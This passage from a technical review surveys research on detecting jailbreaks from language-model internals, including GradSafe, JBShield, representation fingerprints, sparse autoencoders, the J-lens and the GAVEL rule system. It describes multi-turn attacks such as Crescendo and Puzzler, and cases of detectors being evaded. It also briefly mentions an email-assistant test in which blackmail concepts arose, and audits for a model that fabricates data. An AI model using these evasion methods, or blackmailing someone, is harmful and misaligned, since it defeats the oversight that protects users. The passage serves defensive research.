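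Anthropic's follow-up in *Circuits Updates* (2025), a collection of preliminary results, shows how easily the mechanism can change. The team examined a variant of the prompt that spells out the word letter by letter instead of hiding it. The model refused, but features for making the weapon played no visible part. It also refused when the team changed the request to a harmless one about detecting the weapon, wrongly implying that the user had asked how to create one. When the team tried to trace the cause, most of the paths ended in parts of the computation that their method can't explain.

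A detector that relied on the model's internal signal for harmful requests could therefore miss a harmful request when the word is hidden, because the signal comes too late. It could also flag a harmless request that spells the word out, because the signal appears there too.

### Gradients over a conversation

Gradients, like activations, could reveal a harmful request. A gradient describes how a small change to each of a model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, would affect its error on a given text. *GradSafe* (Xie, Fang and colleagues, 2024) proposed a detector that pairs a prompt with the reply "Sure" and computes the gradient for making this reply more likely. For harmful prompts, the gradients on certain parameters point in similar directions.

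Xie and colleagues needed only two harmful and two harmless prompts to find these parameters in Llama 2 7B. They cut the parameter tables into about 2.5 million rows and columns and kept those where the harmful prompts had similar gradients and the harmless ones did not. The average gradient of the harmful prompts serves as a reference **g**. The score of a new prompt x is then

S(x) = cos(gradient for x with "Sure", **g**)

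averaged over the selected rows and columns. On single prompts from two public collections, this separated harmful from harmless better than Llama Guard, which Meta had trained on about 10,000 examples.

Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (*Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, 2026) applied the same score to conversations with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They removed the model's replies, slid a window of W user messages along the conversation, and took the highest window score as the conversation's score. The detector scores each message separately when W = 1, and all of them as one text when W covers the whole conversation.

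Sheta and colleagues compared 537 multi-turn jailbreak attacks written by people with 183 harmless conversations written by a model and 2,000 real ones from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. They matched the WildChat conversations to the attacks in length. They measured separation by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless conversation. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

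With three-message windows, the AUC was 0.98 against the model-written conversations but only 0.76 against the real ones from WildChat. The threshold that worked best on the model-written set flagged 8.7% of those conversations and 90.9% of the real ones. Some of the WildChat conversations contain jailbreak templates or other adversarial-looking text, so a few of these alarms may be justified. The researchers kept those conversations because a detector in use would encounter them too.

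They also ran automated Crescendo attacks, 149 of which succeeded, and repeated on a different model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the test of the human-written attacks. The table gives the AUC against the WildChat conversations in each case.

| Messages per window | Human-written attacks, Llama | Successful Crescendo attacks, Llama | Human-written attacks, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
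| 2 | 0.79 | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| 7 | 0.74 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| All | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.59 |

On Llama, more context made detection worse. The best setting caught only 51% of the human-written attacks at a false positive rate of 10%. Sheta and colleagues attribute the decline to dilution, in which harmless messages in the window add gradients that pull the total away from the harmful reference. This would fit the Microsoft result, in which earlier turns made an answer look more harmless. But dilution doesn't explain the result on Qwen, where reading all the messages together worked best, although no setting worked well.

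In most settings, the detector did worse than guessing on Crescendo, rating successful attacks as more harmless than ordinary conversations. A likely reason is that it reads only the user's messages, while the harmful content in Crescendo tends to appear in the model's replies and the user merely refers back to it. The test therefore shows that the user's messages are not enough for this detector, but it doesn't show that gradients over the full conversation would fail. Length is a less likely reason, though it might explain part of the result. The Crescendo attacks have a median of three user messages, while 1,260 of the 2,000 WildChat conversations have at least four, and a longer conversation has more chances to produce one high score. But the AUC is still only 0.32 in the last row of the table, which doesn't use the highest score in a conversation.

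Llama Guard 3, a text filter, did no better with the same restriction. Given three user messages at a time, it had an AUC of 0.45 on the human-written attacks and 0.15 on the Crescendo attacks. It is designed to classify replies as well as prompts, so these results don't show how it would perform with the whole conversation.

Sheta and colleagues tried three ways to improve the gradient score. Subtracting a baseline for the context lowered the AUC from 0.76 to between 0.67 and 0.72, depending on the version. Removing the directions typical of harmless conversations also lowered the AUC, which suggests that these directions overlap with the signal for attacks. Building the reference from multi-turn attacks gave an AUC of 0.75, compared with 0.78 for single prompts, but this test had only 20 attacks and 20 harmless conversations, too few to rule out a benefit.

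### Where the evidence could still be

Even if a probe trained on single requests classifies the current state as harmless, the model may still represent the harm in a form the probe doesn't recognise. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) reports that representations of harmfulness shift during a conversation and often don't line up with those from single prompts, but become more consistent in direction and easier to separate as the conversation goes on. On this account, the model still represents the harm, and the success of an attack depends partly on separate representations related to refusal. A probe trained on whole conversations might therefore detect harm that a single-request probe misses. Bullwinkel and colleagues did not train such a probe, so their results are compatible with this possibility.

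When the current state really contains no sign of harm, a detector could use readings kept from earlier turns. In a Crescendo attack those turns also look harmless, so a general probe for harm would gain little from them. The detector would need to recognise the separate ingredients, such as the bank's voice, the urgency and the link, and determine whether they are harmful in combination. It could also measure how the state changes from turn to turn, if attacks change it differently from ordinary conversations.

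The remaining place to look for signs of a jailbreak is the model's answer. *TrajGuard* found that at the end of the prompt the activations for jailbreaks often overlap with those for harmless requests, then drift toward a harmful region as the model writes. The hidden-word jailbreak follows this pattern, but the five Crescendo answers looked mostly harmless even when complete. Those answers usually looked much more harmful without the earlier turns, so a detector could run the model on each answer again with only the last request before it. This would take extra computation and could miss answers whose meaning depends on something agreed earlier, such as substitute words. Bullwinkel and colleagues did not test harmless conversations, so the check's false positive rate is unknown.

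## Reading a concept from a single activation

To recognise the bank's voice, the urgency and the link as separate parts, a detector has to read each one from the model's activations. Every activation trace is made of these readings, so a mistake in how the detector reads a concept will recur throughout the trace.

### Two concepts in one prompt

*JBShield* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that reads two concepts at the last token of a prompt. The "toxic" concept is whatever distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, and the "jailbreak" concept is whatever distinguishes jailbreaks from plain harmful requests. The researchers propose that the model recognises the harm in both jailbreaks and plain harmful requests, but that a jailbreak adds something that makes it comply anyway.

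They calibrate the detector with 30 harmless prompts, 30 plainly harmful ones and 30 jailbreaks of one type. For each concept they choose the layer where the activations of the two groups point in the most different directions. To find the toxic direction, they pair each harmful prompt with a random harmless one and subtract the second activation from the first, which gives the differences **d**₁, …, **d**₃₀. They then look for the vector **v** of length 1 that makes this sum as large as possible:

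(**d**₁ · **v**)² + … + (**d**₃₀ · **v**)²

This is the top singular vector of the matrix whose rows are the differences. They find the jailbreak direction the same way, by pairing jailbreaks with plain harmful prompts.

The top singular vector, **v**, is often similar to the average difference, but not always. If the only two differences are (3, 1) and (3, −1), their squared components sum to 18 along the first axis and 2 along the second, so **v** lies along the first axis, as does the average difference. If they are (2, 4) and (2, −4), the sums are 8 and 32, so **v** lies along the second axis, though the average difference still lies along the first. Large accidental differences between paired prompts, such as a difference in subject, can therefore pull **v** away from the concept. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that paired prompts should ideally differ in only one concept, but argue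 from their results that random pairs are good enough.

For a new prompt, the detector subtracts the average harmless activation **m** from the prompt's activation **a** and computes the cosine between the result and the toxic direction:

toxic score = cos(**a** − **m**, **v**)

Suppose activations have just two entries, **m** is (1, 1), **v** is (1, 0) and **a** is (4, 5). The difference **a** − **m** is (3, 4), which has length 5, so its cosine with **v** is 3/5 = 0.6. An activation of (7, 9) would give the difference (6, 8) and the same cosine. The score depends on the activation's direction from the harmless average, not its distance. The jailbreak score works the same way, except that it starts from the average harmful activation and uses the jailbreak direction and its layer.

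The researchers set a separate threshold for each score to maximize the detection rate minus the false positive rate on the calibration prompts. JBShield flags a prompt only if both scores reach their thresholds. For example, if the toxic threshold is 0.5 and the jailbreak threshold is 0.4, JBShield does not flag a prompt with a toxic score of 0.6 and a jailbreak score of 0.3. The prompt would count as a plain harmful request, which the model should refuse on its own.

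### What the two directions pick up

Zhang and colleagues tested JBShield against nine types of attack on five models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, calibrating it separately for each type. Its average accuracy was 0.95 and its average F1 score was 0.94. Llama Guard, the best of the competing filters, scored 0.62 and 0.75.

This comparison is hard to interpret. The researchers say they tested equal numbers of jailbreaks and harmless prompts. A filter that never flags anything would then be right half the time, but they report an accuracy of 0.00 for several competing filters, so they apparently calculated those accuracies on the jailbreaks alone. JBShield's own results include an accuracy of 1.00 with an F1 score of 0.75, which is also impossible with equal numbers. Readers can't work out JBShield's false positive rate from these figures. The harmless prompts were also easy to classify,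 since they came from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions.

A harder test suggests that false alarms can be a serious problem, though Zhang and colleagues describe the result as a slight decline in performance. They took 850 role-play jailbreaks and replaced the harmful request in each with a harmless one. JBShield should have detected the jailbreak concept in these prompts but not the toxic one. On three models, it wrongly detected the toxic concept in 3% to 9% of the prompts. On the other two, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-13B, it did so in 81%, apparently because the toxic direction responded to the role-play itself.

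They also translated the directions into words, using the part of the model that converts its last activation into scores for the next token. In one layer of Mistral-7B, the toxic direction from plain harmful prompts matched words such as "caution" and "warning", and the toxic directions from several types of jailbreak matched similar words. The jailbreak direction varied much more, matching "sure" and "yes" for some attacks, "character" and "persona" for role-play, and "decode" for requests in an encoded alphabet. The "jailbreak concept" therefore covers different ways of getting a model to comply.

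Puzzler is the most informative attack for multi-step jailbreaks, because it gives the model clues to a harmful request without stating it. The toxic direction for Puzzler matched no meaningful words. JBShield still detected the attack with an accuracy of at least 0.81 on every model when calibrated on examples of it, so it must have found some consistent difference from harmless prompts. But when the researchers calibrated it on other attacks, its F1 score on Puzzler fell below 0.2, which they attribute to false alarms. Most of the other attacks contain the full request, in plain or encoded form, so results on them are good evidence that a model can recognise a disguised harmful request but weak evidence that it can recognise one it has to infer.

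The directions affect the model's behaviour. When JBShield flags a prompt, a second component adds the toxic direction to the activations and subtracts the jailbreak direction. This lowered the average attack success rate from 61% to 2%. With only one of the two changes, the rate was 12% or 13%.

In principle, a monitor could compute both scores after every user message and track them across the conversation. But Zhang and colleagues tested only single prompts, and the Microsoft experiments on Crescendo give reason to expect lower toxic scores when earlier turns make a harmful answer look ordinary.

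### Fifteen readings instead of two

Derya and Sunar (2026) showed in *Revisiting JBShield* that JBShield is much less effective at protecting Llama 3 8B against an attacker who knows how it works. They also point out that JBShield has a separate layer and direction for each type of attack, so the defender has to know in advance which type to expect.

Their replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification, takes readings at three layers and at each of the last five tokens of the prompt. Each reading is the cosine between the activation and that layer's refusal direction, the difference between the average activations of 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. Together, the 15 readings form a vector **f**, which the researchers call a fingerprint. The detector measures how unusual the fingerprint is with the Mahalanobis distance:

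distance = √((**f** − **μ**)ᵀ **Σ**⁻¹ (**f** − **μ**))

Here **μ** is the average fingerprint of a group of ordinary prompts, and the matrix **Σ** records how much each reading varies in that group and which readings vary together. Suppose two readings normally rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. The distance is about 1.0 if both are one standard deviation above average, but about 4.5 if one is a standard deviation above and the other a standard deviation below, even though neither reading is unusual by itself.

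The detector measures a prompt's distance from the harmless prompts and from the plainly harmful ones, and flags the prompt if both distances are too large. It therefore needs no examples of jailbreaks. An openly harmful request is close to the harmful group, so the detector doesn't flag it and relies on the model to refuse it.

Derya and Sunar first tested the new detector on 164 prompts that they had optimised to get past JBShield. It caught all of them at a false positive rate of 5%, and 81% of them at 1%. They then tried 50 prompts from each of the nine attacks in the original study. The detector caught all the examples of five attacks, including Puzzler and DrAttack, which splits a request into pieces and has the model put them back together. It caught 96% of the jailbreaks that users had shared online, but only 72% of the role-play attacks and 58% of those from PAIR, in which another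 model keeps rewriting the request in natural language until it works. JBShield had done better on both, with accuracies of 0.97 and 0.77, although it had been given examples of each.

When the attackers also knew the new detector in full, at most 7% of their attempts succeeded, and these took about 13 times as much computation as the attacks on JBShield. These attackers could only add machine-optimised text to a request. The PAIR result is more relevant to multi-step jailbreaks because both kinds of attack use ordinary language. The detector missed 42% of the PAIR prompts, even though they were not designed to evade it.

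The success on Puzzler and DrAttack is encouraging, but the detector may have responded to their unusual formats rather than their harmful meaning, since it flags whatever differs from its calibration prompts. The harmless test prompts came from the same collection as the harmless calibration prompts, so they were unlikely to reveal false alarms on harmless but unusual requests. The detector may also flag long conversations simply because all the calibration prompts were single requests. All the experiments used one model, and the layers would have to be chosen again for a model with a different number of layers.

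### Many concepts without labels

Both of these detectors measure general properties, such as harmfulness or a tendency to refuse. Neither gives a separate reading for the bank, the urgency or the link. A sparse autoencoder could measure many such concepts at once, without labeled examples of each.

Aswal and Hudelot (2025), in *LLMSymGuard*, tried this with Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta. They used 1,500 harmful prompts to train an autoencoder with 8,192 features on the attention outputs of the model's first layer. Most of the features were almost never active. They classified 339 of the remaining 473 as "junk" because they responded to punctuation, common words or set phrases. One of these responded to the word "here" in a sentence that the researchers had put at the start of every prompt. The other 134 features responded to meaningful content, such as crime and ways to avoid the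 police.

All 134 of these features were strongly active for several categories of harm, and 131 of them responded to "Illegal and Dangerous Activities". The researchers attribute this partly to the size of that category, but they also conclude that the autoencoder only partly separates the meanings that the model mixes. A high reading on one of these features therefore doesn't identify a particular concept.

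They then combined the features with simple logical rules. Each feature counts as active on a token if it exceeds its own threshold. A rule that blocks a prompt when any of the 134 features is active anywhere caught 92.8% of the harmful test prompts but also blocked 91.2% of the harmless ones. A rule that requires all 134 to be active at some point blocked nothing. The best compromise was to require at least eight active features on the same token, which caught 78.8% of the harmful prompts and blocked 21.6% of the harmless ones. Llama Guard caught only 39.2% but blocked no harmless prompts. The researchers searched for the best settings, apparently on the test prompts themselves, so these rates are probably optimistic.

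Requiring several features to coincide works better than relying on any one of them, but a false positive rate above 20% is too high for most uses. The choice of layer may be part of the problem. In the example of Dallas and Austin, the intermediate concept Texas appeared only after several layers of computation. An autoencoder on the first layer reads activations that are still close to the individual words, before the model has done much to combine them. This autoencoder also learned its features only from harmful prompts, so nothing in its training favoured features that are absent from harmless text.

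Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, used existing autoencoders for the middle layers of four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They wanted to make the models resist jailbreaks, but their way of choosing features is also useful for detection. They compared the features of a harmful request on its own with those of the same request quoted word for word inside a jailbreak. They looked only at the tokens of the request, which are identical in both versions, so any change in a feature must come from the surrounding text.

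The researchers first discard any feature that changes in more than 95% of 2,020 such pairs, since this probably reflects the style of the templates. A statistical test then picks out the remaining features that change in a consistent direction. During use, the researchers shift these features back toward their values for the plain request to make the model more likely to refuse. This balanced safety and usefulness better than shifting the whole activation, including against types of attack not used in the selection. The balance was worse when the researchers compared whole prompts instead of matched tokens.

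One could make the same comparison for a multi-step jailbreak, using the final request with and without the earlier turns. Bullwinkel and colleagues made a similar comparison with the final answer, but they only classified each activation as harmful or harmless. Comparing features might show which concepts the earlier turns had added or weakened.

Such a comparison may not produce a short, readable list of features, since Assogba and colleagues often needed tens or hundreds for a reliable effect. They suggest that earlier attempts failed because those attempts used only a handful of features and relied too much on automatically written descriptions of them. The main drawback of their method was that it made the models worse at following ordinary instructions. If the features that help a jailbreak also help a model follow legitimate instructions, a detector that uses them may raise false alarms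 on demanding but harmless requests.

### Words the model is disposed to use

A newer method produces readings that are already words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, introduces the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. For each layer, the researchers calculate how a small change to an activation would change the model's final-layer activations at the same token and at later ones. They average this effect over 1,000 prompts, which gives a matrix J for the layer. For an activation **h**, the lens then computes

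word scores = softmax(W · norm(J**h**))

where W is the matrix the model normally uses to score possible next tokens, "norm" rescales the vector, and softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. The words at the top of the list are those that the activation tends to make the model say, now or later. Averaging over many prompts matters because it separates this general tendency from the effect in one particular context.

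Each word in the model's vocabulary has its own direction in each layer. The J-space consists of the activations formed by adding positive amounts of a small number of these directions. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the paper, reports that the J-space can hold a few dozen concepts at once and accounts for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity.

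These few concepts are important for multi-step reasoning. Given an unfinished sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the model had "spider" in its J-space before it answered "8". When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", it answered "6". In a mathematical problem, the intermediate results appeared in the J-space in the right order. When the researchers removed the J-space, performance on multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero, but the model still wrote fluently and could find facts in a text.

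A monitor could therefore plausibly use sequences of concepts from the J-space to detect multi-step jailbreaks. In the phishing conversation, it might find "bank", "urgent" and "link" in successive turns, and perhaps "fake" or "scam" when the model combines them, before the model has written the notice. The closest published example is a prompt injection (an attempt to manipulate a model through outside text) in search results. As the model read the results, "injection" and "fake" appeared in its J-space.

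A single example doesn't show how well the J-lens would detect jailbreaks. The other safety uses that Anthropic describes are audits of the model's own conduct, such as finding signs that it suspects it is being tested or is fabricating data. These audits include no detection rate or false positive rate for jailbreaks.

The method also has limits that would affect such a detector. Its basic form covers only single-token concepts, and "pretending to be a bank" takes several words. Readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise, and those from the last few layers mainly show the next output word. A concept can also influence the model without passing through the J-space. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" there, the model named French as the language of a Spanish passage but still continued the passage in Spanish. A model trained on many bank notices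 might likewise write one without the relevant concepts appearing in the list.

### A concept is not an intention

Even an accurate reading shows only that the model is processing a concept. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user mentions taking a dangerous dose of a medicine, apparently unaware of the danger. "WARNING" and "dangerous" appear in the J-space while the model is still reading the message. The reading is correct and could help the model protect the user, but a monitor that treated it as a sign of bad intent would flag someone who needs help.

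The concept also doesn't show what the model will do. In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked as an email assistant and found evidence of an executive's affair. "Leverage" and "blackmail" appeared in its J-space as it read the emails, but the unmodified model never threatened blackmail in this scenario.

A reading for "phishing" could be equally strong whether a user asks how to recognise a phishing email or asks the model to write one. A second reading for the task, such as explaining or composing, might distinguish these requests, but not two users who type the same words with different aims.

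## Rules over the concepts active in a conversation

A monitor can combine a reading of what the model is doing with a reading of what its text contains. Rozenfeld and colleagues' GAVEL system flags a conversation only when such a combination matches a written rule. JBShield also requires two readings, but it takes both at the end of a prompt and uses the same two general concepts for every attack. GAVEL has 23 narrower concepts, records which have appeared during the conversation, and lets its operator decide which combinations count as a violation.

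### From short texts to a classifier

Rozenfeld and colleagues call each concept a cognitive element. Seven are directives the model gives a person, such as to click on something or send money. Three are tasks, such as creating content, and six are behaviours, such as making threats or posing as a human. The other seven are topics, including taxation and personal information.

To train a classifier, the researchers had GPT-4.1 write short texts that each evoke one element. A text for "threaten", for instance, warns the reader that they will regret not paying. When the researchers ran these texts through the monitored model, the activations often had only a weak connection to the element. They therefore named the element, told the model to think about it while revising the text, and recorded the activations for the words it wrote. This made the elements easier to recognise than a revision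 instruction that didn't name the element.

The activations come from the attention component of each layer. For Mistral-7B, the main model in the study, the researchers join the attention outputs of layers 13 to 26 into one vector for each token. Each of these 14 layers contributes 4,096 numbers, so the vector has 57,344 in total.

Much of the advantage of attention outputs over MLP activations (95.5% against 82.3% on average) comes from one category of misuse, racist content, where the detection rates were 100% and 31%. Excluding that category, the averages are 95.0% and 88.8%. Attention outputs also reduced false alarms on general harmless data from 20.4% to 1.0%.

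The classifier is a small recurrent network that processes five tokens at a time. It gives each element its own probability, and the probabilities don't have to add up to 1, so one token can have several elements. Every training example had only one label, but the classifier still learned to recognise overlapping elements. In 54% of the malicious conversations that GAVEL detected, at least one token had several elements.

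### From elements to a rule

GAVEL stores its findings in a presence vector **s**, which has one entry per element. At token t, with a window of N tokens, the entry for element c is

**s**ₜ[c] = 1 if c was active at any of the last N tokens, and 0 otherwise

In most of the experiments, the window covers the whole conversation, so an entry that becomes 1 stays 1. A rule is a Boolean formula that joins these entries with "and", "or" and "not". When the formula becomes true, GAVEL can stop the model, replace its reply or change its activations, although the researchers tested only detection.

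The rule for phishing is

create content AND (click OR provide information OR personal information)

This is the formula in the researchers' list of rules. Their written-out version for human readers uses "grant" instead of "provide information" and treats personal information as something the model tells a person to give. In the formula, personal information is only a topic, so any mention of someone's private details can satisfy the second half.

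Suppose the classifier makes no mistakes in the phishing example. In its first three replies, the model only explains things and doesn't create a notice or tell anyone to do anything, so all four entries are still 0 when it begins its fourth reply. The table shows a few tokens of that reply.

| Token in the notice | Create content | Click | Provide information | Personal information | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
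| "Dear" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | not met |
| "account" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | not met |
| "please" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | not met |
| "click" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | met |

Because the classifier works on segments of five tokens, the flag might come a few tokens after "click".

The rule matches only when both entries are set. A birthday invitation sets only the entry for creating content, and instructions for using an email program may set only the entry for clicking. For rules that join elements with "and", Rozenfeld and colleagues also define a graded score, the geometric mean of the elements' probabilities, so that one high probability can't make up for another near zero. If two elements have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.01, the score is √(0.9 × 0.01), or about 0.09, whereas an ordinary average would be about 0.46.

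In this example, the rule does not use the first three turns. The notice would satisfy the rule at the same word if the user had asked for it directly. The earlier turns would matter if the model's explanation of links had included a sample instruction to click. The entry for clicking would then already be 1, and GAVEL would raise the flag as soon as the notice began.

The phishing rule would also match a genuine notice written by the bank's own copywriter if it asked the customer to click, because nothing in the rule represents a false identity. Of the 23 elements, the closest to a false identity is posing as a human, which the rule doesn't use.

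### Test results

The nine categories of misuse were phishing, attacks on databases, encouragement of delusions, anti-LGBTQ content, racist content, election propaganda and three kinds of scam. GPT-4.1 wrote the test conversations, which have 7 to 18 exchanges. Each category had 150 misuse conversations and 500 harmless ones on closely related subjects. The researchers set aside 50 of the misuse conversations in each category for choosing thresholds.

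The table shows averages over the nine categories. Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of harmless conversations that a detector does not flag.

| Detector | AUC | Balanced accuracy | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAVEL | 0.99 | 0.96 | below 1% |
| Activation classifier for whole misuse categories | 0.97 | 0.92 | 7% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 3% |
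| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0% |
| JBShield | 0.41 | 0.63 | 1% |

The activation classifier in the second row is the most useful comparison, because it reads the same model's attention outputs but learns each misuse category as a whole. It flagged 35% of the harmless conversations related to phishing, while GAVEL flagged none. This supports splitting misuse into elements. However, the researchers trained the category classifier only on misuse, so it had no harmless examples to learn the difference from. GAVEL's training had none either, but its handwritten rules supply part of that distinction. A category classifier trained on both kinds of conversation might do as well as GAVEL.

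Rozenfeld and colleagues also had GPT-4 judge the text of the conversations. When it wasn't given the definitions behind GAVEL's rules, GPT-4 detected 92% of the misuse on average and flagged 0.1% of the harmless conversations. In the same comparison, GAVEL detected 94% and flagged 1%. So on plainly worded misuse, reading activations had no clear advantage over giving the text to a capable model.

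Adding the definitions raised GPT-4's average false positive rate to nearly 6%, mainly because the model flagged 30% of the harmless conversations about elections. GAVEL's election rule may explain this, since it prohibits creating any content about electoral politics, even a neutral guide to voting.

In a test of hidden advertising, where a model promotes a medical service while appearing to give impartial advice, GAVEL detected 73% of 250 conversations and GPT-4 detected 24%. GAVEL's rule required healthcare, either deception or promotion, and either building trust or playing a role. GAVEL flagged one of 100 harmless conversations and GPT-4 flagged none, so a judge that flagged conversations more readily might have detected more of the advertising. When the researchers diluted or disguised the original nine kinds of misuse, GAVEL's detection rate also usually held up better than GPT-4's.

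The very low false positive rates in the table call for some caution. In the study's comparisons, the rates for harmless conversations related to online shopping scams were 0%, 4% and 14%. The rule for these scams requires personal information, a means of payment and any directive. An honest shop's assistant could meet all three conditions while taking an order, so a high rate would not be surprising.

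The researchers also ran GAVEL on 1,000 harmless conversations from two public collections. It flagged 8.8% of those from UltraChat, which contains instructional chats, and 0.8% of those from DialogSum, which contains everyday dialogues. Conversations with an assistant that people use for writing are probably more like UltraChat's, and a rate of 8.8% means interrupting about one harmless conversation in eleven.

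GPT-4.1 wrote both the short training texts and the test conversations, so a shared style may have made detection easier. Tests on three outside collections reduce this concern somewhat. An automated tool produced the elements and rules for these tests, and GAVEL detected 76% of the phishing examples and 91% to 98% of those in the other categories. The researchers don't give false positive rates for these tests, and the phishing result is well below the 95% on their own conversations.

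There is better evidence that the elements don't depend on particular words. Trained only on English texts, GAVEL detected 95% of phishing conversations in Spanish and 86% in Mandarin, with false positive rates of at most 2%. The same texts and rules also worked for versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The operator of a new model still has to run the texts through it and train a new classifier, because activations differ between models.

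GAVEL has little overhead. It adds 0.21 milliseconds to the 31.8 that Mistral-7B takes for each token, or about a tenth of a second over a 500-token reply. The classifier uses about 150 megabytes of graphics memory.

### Order and distance

The presence vector doesn't record when an element appeared, so the order of elements and the distance between them don't affect the result. Suppose a user asks how to change the font in an email program, and the model tells them to click on the settings menu. Eight turns later, the model writes a birthday invitation. The entry for clicking has been 1 since the first reply, so the phishing rule is met when the invitation begins.

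A long window accumulates classification errors. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gives a 40.1% chance of at least one false alarm in ten independent opportunities when the false alarm rate is 5%. Suppose the classifier wrongly finds each of two elements in 5% of turns, independently. After ten turns, the chance that it has wrongly found both at least once is 0.401 × 0.401, or about 16%. If the rule required both elements in the same turn, the chance of a false match would be only 2.5%. After 20 turns, the two figures would be about 41% and 5%.

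An ordered rule could prevent some of these false alarms. As an illustration, one could replace the clicking part of the phishing rule with

create content at token i, then click at token j, where i < j ≤ i + 200

This rule flags the phishing notice, where "click" follows the greeting within a few dozen tokens, but not the birthday invitation, which came long after the instruction to click. Rozenfeld and colleagues did not test such a rule, though they suggest shorter windows and rules that follow changes over time as future work.

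Rules of this kind are common in computer security, the field from which GAVEL borrows the idea of shared rules. According to Google Cloud, its SecOps product by default gathers matching events within a time window in any order, so a rule's author must compare the events' times to require a particular order. Elastic's *Event correlation (EQL) rules* describes rules for ordered sequences and for sequences in which an expected event is missing, such as a login with no logout. A comparable rule for a customer service model might flag a disclosure of account details without a prior identity check.

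*Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) comes closer to ordered rules over activations. An encoder turns each observation into a vector, and the monitor checks whether that vector lies within a chosen distance of a reference vector. The monitor then applies a formula to the sequence of results. The method is for autonomous systems that perceive their surroundings, so it shows how one could write such rules but not whether they would detect jailbreaks.

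Order also matters for only some harms. In a romance scam, the model builds trust before it asks for money. A rule that requires this order would not flag a conversation in which the model first explains a bank transfer and later chats warmly about something else. But in the phishing example, the user could ask about links first and banks last and get the same notice, which a rule requiring the bank, the urgency and the link in that order would not flag. When the parts of a request work in any order, it helps that the presence vector does not record order, and only the length of the window needs attention. A short window reduces accidental matches, but it may not cover all the parts of an attack that is spread over a long conversation.

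### Readable rules and unforeseen combinations

When a rule is met, GAVEL can show the formula and the tokens that satisfied it, while a probe that gives only a high score for "harmful" offers no such explanation. For the birthday invitation, an auditor would see that the instruction to click came from the first reply and had nothing to do with the invitation. The auditor could then shorten the window or change the rule without retraining anything.

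Another benefit of keeping the rule outside the classifier, as GAVEL does, is that changing the formula changes the verdict on every conversation where the old and new formulas disagree. By contrast, in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) tested detectors that judge whether a case complies with a written rule. One of them located the relevant clause in 91% to 95% of cases, but its verdict barely changed when the researchers replaced that clause with one permitting the same conduct.

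This guarantees only that GAVEL applies the rule to the entries it has. If the classifier mistakes a description of a threat for a threat, the explanation will look clear and still be wrong. Many rules also depend on more than whether a concept is present. Sadhu and colleagues give the example of a requirement to delete data within 90 days. An entry of 0 or 1 for "keeps data" can't show whether the data was kept for 80 days or 400.

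GAVEL's main drawback is that someone has to foresee each harmful combination. The 23 elements form 253 pairs and 1,771 groups of three, most of them harmless, and GAVEL does not detect any combination that no rule covers. Some ingredients of the phishing example, including the voice of a bank, have no element. Adding one requires new texts and more training, so operators can avoid retraining only when their rules use existing elements. The researchers' automated tool can write the texts and propose rules, but a person must first describe the misuse.

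Rozenfeld and colleagues hope that organisations will share elements and rules, as security teams already share descriptions of known attacks. A shared collection would help most with kinds of misuse that someone has already seen. In July 2026, SC Media's *New AI security approach analyzes model internals* still described GAVEL as a research project.

Even a well-known kind of misuse can evade its rule if the user splits up the request. If the phisher writes the notice without the model's help, the model never creates it, so the phishing rule isn't met. A rule that flagged the three explanations together would catch this attempt, but would also flag the bank's copywriter and anyone else who wants to know how such messages work.

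## Traces within one prompt, across tokens and layers

GAVEL's phishing rule can match only after the model has begun to write, but a detector that reads the prompt can act earlier. The simplest such detector is a final-token probe, which reads only the activation at the prompt's last token. In *Before the Last Token*, Doda (2026) examined what these probes miss.

Doda's probes follow SafeSwitch, a system in which a probe controls whether a second component switches on and makes the model refuse. If the probe misses a request, the second component never runs. Doda trained the probes on plain harmful requests and harmless prompts, but no jailbreaks, and tested them on new harmful requests, both plain and inside jailbreak templates. These templates are ready-made texts that surround a request with role-play or other framing. The harmless test prompts came from XSTest, a collection of innocent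 prompts that resemble dangerous ones.

| Share of prompts flagged | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | OLMo3 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 95.0% | 94.6% | 95.0% |
| The same requests in templates | 72.2% | 86.9% | 63.6% |
| Harmless XSTest prompts | 23.0% | 32.5% | 36.0% |

A lower threshold would catch more of the disguised requests but raise false positive rates that are already high. A larger probe didn't solve the problem either. These probes compress each activation to 64 numbers before classifying the request. When Doda raised this to 1,024, detection of disguised requests rose to 78.0% on Llama, hardly changed on Mistral and fell to 55.7% on OLMo3.

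The missed jailbreaks did differ from harmless prompts at the last token, but mostly in directions the probes could not read. Doda took the difference between the average missed jailbreak and the average harmless training prompt, and found that only 2.4% to 3.5% of its squared length lay in directions the probe could read. For activations with 4,096 entries, even a random direction would have about 1.6% (64/4,096) of its squared length there.

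Doda also ran the same probes at every token of the missed jailbreaks, and found the original request word for word in 279 of the 696. The highest score within the request was about 0.95 to 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1, but by the last token it had dropped to between 0.12 and 0.17. Plain harmful requests kept high scores to the end.

### Combining the scores of many tokens

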